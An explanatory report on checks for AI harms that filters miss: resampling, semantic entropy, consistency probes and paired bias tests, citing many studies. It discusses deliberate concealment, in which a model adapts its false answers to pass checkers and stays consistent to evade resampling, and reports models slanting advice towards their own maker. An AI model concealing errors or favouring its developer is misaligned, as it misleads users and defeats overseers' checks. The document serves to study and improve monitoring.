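# Resampling, consistency checks, audits and outcome monitoring as safeguards against AI harms that filters cannot see

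## Which harms can output filters and permission rules not see?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request and, when its operator connects it to other software, can also take actions such as opening a file or sending a message. Companies that offer these models to the public usually add automatic safeguards such as output filters, which screen what a model writes, and permission rules, which limit what it can do. Both stop a good deal of harm, but they do little about wrong answers that are polite, on topic and within the rules. Finding those answers takes other evidence, which can come from asking the model again, comparing its answers with each other or with another model's, having an expert review them, or tracking what happened to the people who took the advice.

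### What the two safeguards judge

An output filter checks a model's output before the user receives it. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a safety classifier screens the text and a refusal replaces it if the classifier rates it unsafe. One such classifier is OpenAI's Moderation API. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and illicit activity, and flags the text when a score passes a threshold that OpenAI keeps internal. The categories cover offensive or dangerous content, but none of them covers bad advice.

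Permission rules set which records a model may open, whom it may write to, and which steps need a human's approval. The software around the model enforces these rules on every action the model requests. For example, a pharmacy might let an assistant look up a patient's prescriptions but block any request to change one until a pharmacist approves it. The software checks only whether the request complies with the rules, so it allows a permitted lookup even if the assistant then misinterprets the record.

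*Test-Time Safety Alignment* defines its filter as a function, h(y), where y is the output text and h(y) is the highest score in any category. Because the text is the only input, identical texts always get the same score. Suppose two patients receive the same message, that two tablets a day are fine for them. That dose is safe for one but dangerous for the other, whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. No threshold can stop one message and pass the other. Permission rules likewise give two identical requests the same verdict, even if one of them rests on a misreading of the patient's record.

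Developers can build filters with more domain knowledge. The general filters that model providers offer do not address unsafe exercise advice or medical advice. *Bloom* (2025) describes a health-coaching system whose developers wrote a classifier for each of these risks and had a second prompt rewrite any message that a classifier marked as harmful. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* takes a written policy along with the content and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so developers can define for themselves what it should flag. Filters like these catch more harms when the danger is clear from the text. For example, a classifier with instructions about exercise injuries can flag advice to run on a broken ankle. But a policy of "flag any wrong dose" works only if the classifier can work out the right dose, possibly from facts about the patient that are not in the text.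 A classifier that could do this would in effect be a second model giving a medical opinion, and its value would depend on how good that opinion was.

### Harm that the single output does not show

Unobservable harm is harm that nobody can recognise from the output or action alone when the model produces it. Other evidence may still reveal it, and the harm need not be small.

As a running example, suppose an assistant gives 100,000 pieces of medication advice a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and all 1,000 pass every filter and permission rule. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic and are not an estimate for any real product. For each harmful piece of advice, there are 99 harmless ones that look much like it.

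Judging whether advice is wrong requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the model being examined. A laboratory value or a pharmacist's review of the case can supply it, but it is often missing. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) could measure how strongly models tend towards particular errors only on tasks with a well-defined target, such as the right option in an exam question or the tests that a piece of code has to pass. Open-ended questions about AI safety had no such target, so they measured how much the answers varied but not this tendency. Most of the 100,000 medication questions would also arrive without a known correct answer.

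People would need these safeguards much less if they could be sure that the assistant was careful. Carefulness is a disposition, meaning a model's trained tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including those nobody checks. Being sure of a disposition is difficult because people infer it from behaviour they have looked at, but want to rely on it for behaviour they haven't.

### Search, experience and credence

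Economists have described a similar problem with ordinary purchases. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspecting a product before buying it, from experience qualities, which the buyer can determine only later. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase". A single good can have all three. *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) gives the example of a restaurant meal, where the diner knows the price before ordering and the taste after eating, but never learns whether the ingredients were organic.

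Medication advice divides the same way. The patient can tell at once whether the reply is clear and courteous, and by evening whether the headache has gone. They may never find out whether they needed that drug rather than a safer one or none. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical and legal advice among the classical examples of credence goods. Roughly speaking, filters can assess only the search qualities of the advice.

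The literature on credence goods also explains why waiting for results will not settle every case. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, note that customers can typically judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that needed only a motor adjustment but got a new engine. The car runs, so the owner cannot tell that the new engine was unnecessary. Similarly, a patient advised to take too weak a drug still has the complaint, but a patient advised to take an unnecessary drug may see no sign of the error unless the drug itself does damage.

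Expert advice can sometimes be judged, even when doing so is difficult. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with a medical education might be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may differ from other patients in health or in willingness to have surgery, so unnecessary treatment may not explain the whole gap. Still, no individual patient could have noticed the gap, because finding it required comparing groups. Some harms from AI advice can probably be found only this way too.

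The theory assumes that customers know what they are unable to judge. Lantzy and colleagues found this assumption apparently untested, and it transfers badly to AI users. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for real legal problems. A minority had compared several models, but far more posts mentioned no verification. The researchers conclude that people acted because the advice read like a lawyer's and reassured them. Some people may have checked the advice without saying so, but it would be unwise to count the user as a safeguard.

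### Sorting harms by what would expose them

The economists' scheme sorts qualities by when the buyer can judge them. For AI outputs, it helps to sort harms more finely, by the evidence that would reveal them. The examples below are invented and involve the medication assistant.

| Evidence that would expose the harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Another sample from the same model | Asked again in the same words, the assistant gives a different maximum dose |
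| An answer to a related question | It approves taking drug A with drug B, then warns a second patient against taking B with A |
| Another model | A model from a different company gives half the dose |
| An expert with time | A pharmacist opens the patient's record and finds the kidney disease that makes the dose too high |
| Later events | Patients who followed the advice turn up in hospital with bleeding more often than comparable patients |
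| Nothing available | Two drugs are both accepted treatment, the patient does slightly worse on one than she would have done on the other, and nobody can rerun her illness |

Many harms belong in several rows. A wildly wrong dose might show up in every row but the last, and then the evidence that is easiest to get is enough. The rows also differ in what their evidence can establish. A second sample, a related answer or another model's answer can reveal a disagreement, which shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. Agreement doesn't establish ground truth either, because the answers may all share the same mistake. Checking with the pharmacist or the hospital records comes closer to ground truth but takes more time and money, and even the pharmacist can't help with tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

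Some harm will stay in the last row whatever anyone spends. How much is hard to say, for the obvious reason.

### Four causes of the same wrong answer

Two identical pieces of bad advice can have quite different origins, and the origin decides which evidence will exist.

The simplest of these harms is a random error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked to name the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same gene. The researchers call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and also arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random choices.

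A stable mistake comes back every time. The model may have learned a common misconception from its training text, or its reasoning may fail in the same way whenever a certain kind of problem comes up. Farquhar and colleagues keep both of these apart from confabulation. Hägele and colleagues turn the contrast between slips and stable mistakes into a quantity by splitting a model's error on a question into two parts:

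error = bias² + variance

In a multiple-choice exam, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently. The researchers draw at least 30 answers to most questions and compute the share of the error that comes from variance. A share of 0 means that any error is perfectly consistent, and a share of 1 means that every error is inconsistent. If the medication assistant gives a child the adult dose in all 30 answers, the share is 0. If it gives the right dose 20 times and various wrong doses ten times, most of its error is variance. The calculation requires the correct dose, so it can describe errors on questions somebody has already solved but cannot by itself find new errors.

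Systematic slant is a lean in one direction across many outputs, each of which might be defensible alone. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) had more than 500 people choose job candidates, and gave some of them recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates by race. Participants picked majority-white sets of candidates 49.3 per cent of the time without recommendations, and 90.4 per cent of the time when the recommendations favoured white candidates for high-status jobs. Recommendations slanted the other way changed their choices by about as much. The experiment shows that people tend to follow slanted recommendations, but not how common slant is in real hiring software, because the researchers built it in. Recommending either of two equally qualified applicants is acceptable, so the wrong is in the pattern across many recommendations.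 A medication assistant would be slanted in the same way if it named one manufacturer's product whenever several would do, and a reviewer who read its answers one at a time might approve them all.

The remaining cause, and the most disputed, is deliberate concealment, in which the model produces a harmful answer in a form likely to pass inspection. Farquhar and colleagues list one version, a model that "lies" (their quotation marks) in pursuit of a reward. "Deliberate" here means that the output depends on what a checker is likely to notice; it need not imply consciousness. The model may therefore adapt its concealment when someone adds a new check, whereas a slip, a misconception or a slant would stay the same.

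Slant and concealment count as bias in the formula above if they are steady. Comparing repeated answers can therefore separate slips from the other three causes, but it cannot distinguish an honest misconception from a lie. The 1,000 harmful pieces of advice in the invented deployment could come from any mixture of the four causes.

### Five checks, and what it means to need no trust

Five checks look for the evidence listed in the table. Resampling asks the same model the same question several times and compares the answers. A consistency probe is a set of questions whose true answers must have a known logical relation, so a contradiction reveals an error. A cross-check compares one model's answer or judgement with a different model's. In a random audit, experts examine a random sample of outputs the model has already produced. Outcome monitoring tracks what happens in the world after people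 or systems act on the outputs.

All five checks run from outside, without access to the model's inner workings. People have long argued over whether safety should depend on outside checks at all or on the model's dispositions, and part of the appeal of these checks is that they seem to need no trust in dispositions. Strictly, a check needs no such trust only if it would work the same whatever the model's motives. Suppose two assistants each give 1,000 harmful pieces of advice a month, one through carelessness and the other deliberately, while trying to get them past its checkers. A check meets the standard if it flags as large a share of the second assistant's harmful advice as of the first's. A check that ignores motives when it compares answers can still fail, because a motive can change the answers themselves, for instance by making a false one come out the same every time. A check that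 caught only careless errors would also fail, since anyone relying on it would have to assume that the model was merely careless.

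## What does asking the same model again reveal?

A language model's output is partly random, so resampling can expose a wrong answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Some wrong answers come back the same every time, and resampling misses those.

### From ten answers to one score

The method goes back to two papers. In one, *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more from each prompt. In the best-performing version, a model judged whether each of the 20 supported each sentence of the original, and sentences were ranked by the share of passages that did not support them. The researchers had labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand, 73 per cent of them as at least partly false. The ranking scored 93.4 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding false sentences without flagging true ones,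 compared with 73.0 for a random ranking. Four extra passages worked nearly as well as 20.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, compares the meanings of whole answers. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question K times, each time from a fresh start. Farquhar and colleagues used K = 10 for short answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "at most 4 grams a day" and "the daily limit is 4,000 mg" do. A language model makes this judgement.
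3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of the K answers in group c and the sum runs over all the groups.
4. If H is above a chosen threshold, withhold the answer, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model.

Suppose ten answers about a dose are grouped by meaning into sets of six, three and one. Their entropy is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). For ten answers, H ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when they all have different meanings.

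*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) includes a case where the last step worked. A small model wrongly answered D to a multiple-choice question, assigning that letter a probability close to 1. Five fresh samples gave D, A, B, D and C, so taking the most common answer would have repeated the mistake. But their entropy was 1.92 bits, above the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

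Grouping can also go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Both answers were right, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the question.

Resampling also costs more, since drawing ten answers to each of the assistant's 100,000 monthly questions means generating a million answers a month. In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch thought the extra expense worthwhile. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, said that it "only covers one little corner of this space".

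### Why the score measures instability and not error

The formula for H does not measure whether answers are correct. Suppose a particular wrong answer appears with probability q in each draw, and the operator flags any disagreement. The wrong answer passes only if all K draws produce it, which happens with probability q^K.

| Chance of the wrong answer in each draw (q) | Passes 5 draws | Passes 10 draws | Passes 50 draws |
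|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 82% | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Extra draws help a great deal against an error that comes and goes, but very little against one that is nearly certain. The same arithmetic applies to right answers. A correct dose that appears in only half of all draws will fail a five-draw test 97 per cent of the time. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reached the same conclusion from experiments: existing techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". (A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a model.)

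Instability is still some evidence of error, because models tend to vary more when they are wrong. The usual measure of how well it predicts error is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Farquhar and colleagues' method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

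For someone deciding whether to use the check, its sensitivity (the fraction of harmful outputs it flags) matters more. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set the threshold for semantic entropy so that the check wrongly flagged 20 per cent of correct answers. On two sets of factual questions, 30.3 and 33.7 per cent of hallucinations scored below that threshold, so the check caught about two-thirds of them. If those rates held for the invented medication assistant, the check would flag roughly 680 of the 1,000 harmful pieces of advice, along with 19,800 harmless ones. A pharmacist would have to read about 30 flagged answers to find each harmful one.

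Agreement can be a much worse guide on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 answers per question. One of the models was GPT-4.1, released by OpenAI in April 2025. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent, and its agreement predicted correctness better. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, some of the agreement proved to come from their position on the list.

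Choosing a model because its answers are steady would therefore be a mistake. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how uniformly models applied medical concepts across related prompts, a broader kind of consistency than repeating an answer. At a given level of medical knowledge, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, though, consistency did not predict which concepts the model would get wrong.

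### How many errors are stable?

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats whenever someone asks the same question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted these errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each wrong answer to a trivia or science question, they drew 15 more answers to the same question. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original.

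Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. If this trend continues, resampling will catch a smaller fraction of errors as models improve, even though the models will make fewer errors overall.

Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models, using equal numbers of varying and self-consistent errors to make the comparison fair. The ranges below cover all four models and both sets of questions.

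| Detector | What it uses | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probabilities the model assigned to its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | The probability it assigns to "True" when asked about its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

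Semantic entropy does poorly here almost by definition. Self-consistent errors are errors that the model repeats when asked again, so they score near zero, while some correct answers vary and look more suspicious. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those detectors to do badly. The probe held up best, but it needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

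In a smaller pilot, Li and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answer questions from a reading-comprehension benchmark ten times each. In about 12 per cent of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. This figure probably undercounts stable errors, because a mistake repeated in different words would not have been included.

The number of errors that look stable also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. Suppose a model's answer depends on one word, and the model has a 0.8 probability of choosing the wrong word and 0.2 of choosing the right one. At temperature 1, all 15 draws are wrong 3.5 per cent of the time. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the probability of the right word drops from 0.2 to about 0.06. All 15 draws are then wrong 40 per cent of the time.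 Some of the errors they counted may therefore have been less stable than they looked.

Such near misses appear to be common. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that, across nine models, the model had put a probability of at least 0.2 on the right concept in 16 to 47 per cent of hallucinations. The share rose with model size. Sampling at a higher temperature should expose some of these errors, but it would also make correct answers vary more.

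Most of these studies used models that answer directly, but many newer models write out a chain of reasoning first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of this reasoning. Two Qwen3 models answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems eight times with reasoning switched on and eight times with it off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. But the models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems where fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. Entropy over the eight answers remained a good guide to errors overall, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 across models. Reasoning seems to reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by resampling.

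### Errors that build on each other

Resampling can also miss errors in long answers, because a model treats what it has already written as given. An assistant that misstates a patient's kidney function in its opening paragraph may then derive a dose, a schedule and a warning from the mistake. Each later claim follows from the text before it, so resampling only what comes after the mistake may produce little disagreement.

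Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy misses such snowballing errors. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked the claims by web search. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on the later claims. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also nearly four times as many later claims as first ones.

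The signal keeps about two-thirds of its strength, so Chakrabarti goes too far in calling the detector blind. These figures are also averages over false claims only, and estimating how many false claims a detector with a real threshold would miss requires the scores of true claims as well. Resampling the whole answer from the original question would be a sensible precaution, because the model might not repeat the opening mistake.

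### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues tried to make models repeat the same errors less consistently. They trained models on several phrasings of the same correct answer, hoping that correct answers would then vary only in wording while hallucinations would vary in meaning. AUROC rose in 26 of 27 combinations of model, question set and training variant, at best from 0.73 to 0.84. With the threshold again set to flag 20 per cent of correct answers, the share of hallucinations missed fell from 33.7 to 19.0 per cent on one question set and from 30.3 to 22.4 per cent on the other.

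Some of that gain may have little to do with diversity. In the case that improved most, ordinary training on the same kind of question had already raised AUROC to 0.80. One variant also cut Llama 3's accuracy on trivia questions from 69 to 61 per cent, although another, which rewarded the model for listing varied answers, kept accuracy steady. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this fix, which excludes most outsiders who would want to check the model.

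Tan and colleagues found that when one of their models made a self-consistent error, a model from another family consistently made the same error only 9.6 per cent of the time. So they fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's internal activity, and combined the result with the original probe. AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.01 to 0.08, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when the probes were tested on a different set of questions from the one they were trained on. In one test, a probe on a much larger second model did nearly as well alone (0.87) as the combination (0.88). That is encouraging for outsiders, who could run such a probe without access to the model they are checking, though they would still need answers marked right or wrong to train it.

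A third approach collects more kinds of evidence from the same model. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy, the effect of rephrasing the question, and whether a direct answer matched one reached by explicit reasoning. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.81 on 7,617 examples, against 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. But the comparison favours the combination because it was trained on labelled examples, and all the examples came from one small model. On each of the seven question sets separately, it scored only 0.54 to 0.75, so the pooled figure may overstate its performance. It was close to chance on a set with many unanswerable questions, where the model made up answers without any sign of uncertainty.

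### What this means for the four causes

Resampling is well suited to random errors. It is poorly suited to stable mistakes, and the repairs above recover only some of them.

A stable bias persists however many times the model is asked, because every answer comes from the same biased model. Suppose two manufacturers make equally good versions of a drug and the assistant names the first one's product 95 per cent of the time. Ten answers will all name that product about 60 per cent of the time. If the assistant favours it only 70 per cent of the time, the answers will usually differ, but this doesn't indicate an error, since either product would do. A thousand answers would measure the 70 per cent rate quite precisely, but the operator would still need some outside reason to think it should be 50 per cent.

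How well resampling detects deliberate concealment depends on how consistently the model conceals. A false answer that appeared in one draw out of ten would stand out as clearly as an accidental error, but one that appeared every time would score zero for inconsistency. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address models that systematically mislead the user. None of these experiments involved a model trying to evade the check, so they don't show how much less it would detect in that case. But such a model would only need to repeat the same false answer, so an operator who depends on resampling still has to trust the model not to deceive.

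## What do contradictions between a model's answers reveal?

Resampling can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, but that answer may contradict the model's answer to a different question. Suppose the medication assistant always gives 4 grams as a patient's daily limit for a drug, but always approves 5 grams a day for the same patient. At least one of those answers is wrong. Consistency probes, which test for such contradictions, can prove that a model has made an error even when nobody knows the right answer. However, many errors never produce a contradiction.

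### How a contradiction proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general form. Call the questions x₁, x₂ and so on, and the model's answer to a question f(x). A probe needs two relations, P and Q, such that whenever P holds between the questions, Q must hold between their true answers. The model is consistent if its own answers satisfy Q as well:

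P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the example above, P is that both questions concern the same patient and drug, and Q is that no approved dose exceeds the limit. Whoever writes the probe must be sure that Q follows from P, but doesn't need to know the true limit. A violation doesn't show which answer is wrong.

The simplest check uses a complementary pair, meaning a question and its opposite, such as "Is this dose safe for her?" and "Is this dose unsafe for her?" If the model says yes to both, or no to both, exactly one of the answers is wrong. Counting the contradictory pairs gives a minimum error rate. If 600 of 10,000 pairs contain a contradiction, at least 600 of the 20,000 answers are wrong, or 3 per cent. The true rate may be much higher, because a pair with two wrong answers looks consistent. Complementary pairs can also give a lower bound on how often two models share an error.

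Fluri and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, including chess, where people struggle to grade a single answer. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a player has only one legal move, that move cannot change who is winning, so the scores before and after it should match. Across 400,000 positions, the two scores differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01 per cent.

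Language models did much worse at forecasting. The researchers asked for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not, which should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 in 52.6 per cent of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9 per cent for GPT-4, both OpenAI models. In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5 per cent), it refused bail at first but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

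These rates are out of date, because far stronger models have replaced the ones in the study. By October 2025, most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on simple checks, such as never rating a bitcoin price above $220,000 as more likely than one above $200,000. Checks with more parts are harder. In 2023, GPT-4 had already improved greatly on negation, but it still failed badly on Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, in 58.8 per cent of cases.

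### Measuring a contradiction by a bettor's profit

Forecasts of 50 per cent for an event and 51 per cent for its opposite are inconsistent, but the inconsistency hardly matters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of a contradiction by how much money a bettor could make from it without risk.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and a bookmaker buys and sells tickets at prices of $0.60 and $0.50 to match. The first ticket pays $1 if the event happens, and the second pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells the bookmaker one of each and collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps 10 cents either way.

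At fixed prices the bettor could repeat this trade forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a bookmaker who moves the prices as the bettor trades. For an event with probability a and a negation with probability b, the largest profit the bettor can guarantee is:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the sum of the two roots is about 0.548 + 0.447 = 0.995, so V ≈ 0.01. The bettor earns this by trading until the prices reach about 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. When a and b add up to 1, V is zero. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but V is then about 0.057, because the measure penalises errors near certainty more heavily. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01.

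### Do contradictions track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared the profits on ten checks with each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table gives the correlations for six of the checks, on questions from prediction markets and on questions generated from news articles. A correlation near 1 means that forecasters with larger contradictions were also less accurate.

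| Check | What must hold | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Longer conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | The chance of both fits the chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | The chances of A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A leaves its chance unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
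| Or | The chance of either fits the chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |

The conditional checks tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation and paraphrase did so only on the market questions, and the "or" check barely tracked it. Part of the pattern must come from stronger models being generally better. But error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional checks seem to measure something more specific. The sample was small, built from eight models with different prompts.

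Newer models show a similar link. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.91. The guaranteed profit, this time at fixed prices, ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar bet.

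Probes can reveal contradictions that resampling misses. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the fifteen models, gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of questions. Its contradictions were therefore mostly stable, and repeating a single question would have revealed very few of them. But they depended on the wording, and grew when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent.

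These correlations all compare whole models, so they could help an operator choose between two assistants, but they don't show how many of one assistant's wrong answers a probe would catch. Reducing a forecaster's contradictions also didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built one that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to agree better. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others. Improving accuracy to reduce contradictions seems more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which training a model on real outcomes also reduced its contradictions.

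When a probe finds a contradiction, someone still has to decide which answer to drop. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues for comparing the evidence and reasoning the model gave for each forecast. That is sensible for forecasts, but a model's stated reasoning can be wrong too. For the medication assistant, holding back both answers and asking a pharmacist would be safer.

### Paired tests for slant

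Resampling could show that the assistant recommends one manufacturer's product 70 per cent of the time, but not whether that preference is justified. In a paired test, the tester changes one detail that should not matter, such as the patient's name or which company stands to gain, and keeps everything else the same. For this assistant, the tester would describe two equivalent products, collect many answers, then swap the manufacturers' names and ask again. If the assistant still favours the same manufacturer after the swap, it is biased. In terms of P and Q, the questions differ only in an irrelevant detail, so the answers should not differ systematically.

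In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries about negotiating a job offer to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The queries described candidates with the same qualifications and changed only the first name and pronouns. All four models advised men to ask for more money than women. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also ranked 25 other terms by priority, and tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women and share options higher for men.

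A woman who received this advice would have had no reason to object, because the salary would have looked plausible and the remote work welcome. She would have learned little even by comparing it with one man's advice, because the gaps were only 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's figure would exceed a randomly chosen woman's only 54 to 65 per cent of the time. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 50 answers for each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the largest gap, and about 800 for the smallest.

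Other paired tests change who benefits from the answer. In one test from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Three Claude models gave a probability 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was one of five others. Two GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers concede that a model might have taken the question to be partly about the named company, which would be a legitimate reason for its answer to change.

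That excuse is weaker for their test of career advice. The user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for relevant research papers. One paper that Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited argues that employees can reshape their jobs, which makes a dull offer look better. The model cited it in 50 per cent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15 per cent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Citing the paper is defensible in either case, so the slant is visible only in the difference in frequency.

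The result of a paired test depends on how the tester builds it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same demographic group changed the answers in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. It also cites a replication that changed only applicants' names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and switching between rating and ranking applicants made about as much difference as changing the names. A single null result is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is fair. The changed detail must also be one that should not affect the answer. A patient's name should not affect a dose, but age often should and sex sometimes should.

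### A coherent falsehood passes

Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. The forecasts are absurd but coherent, and no bettor could exploit them for a guaranteed profit. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks. Similarly, if the medication assistant has learned that a drug's limit is 6 grams when it is 4, it will approve 5 grams, deny that 5 grams is too much, and never contradict itself.

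Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often models are consistent in their wrong answers. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then altered each question in up to ten ways, for instance by rewording or translating it or reordering the options. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60 per cent were highly consistent across the altered versions. In more than three-quarters of these, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

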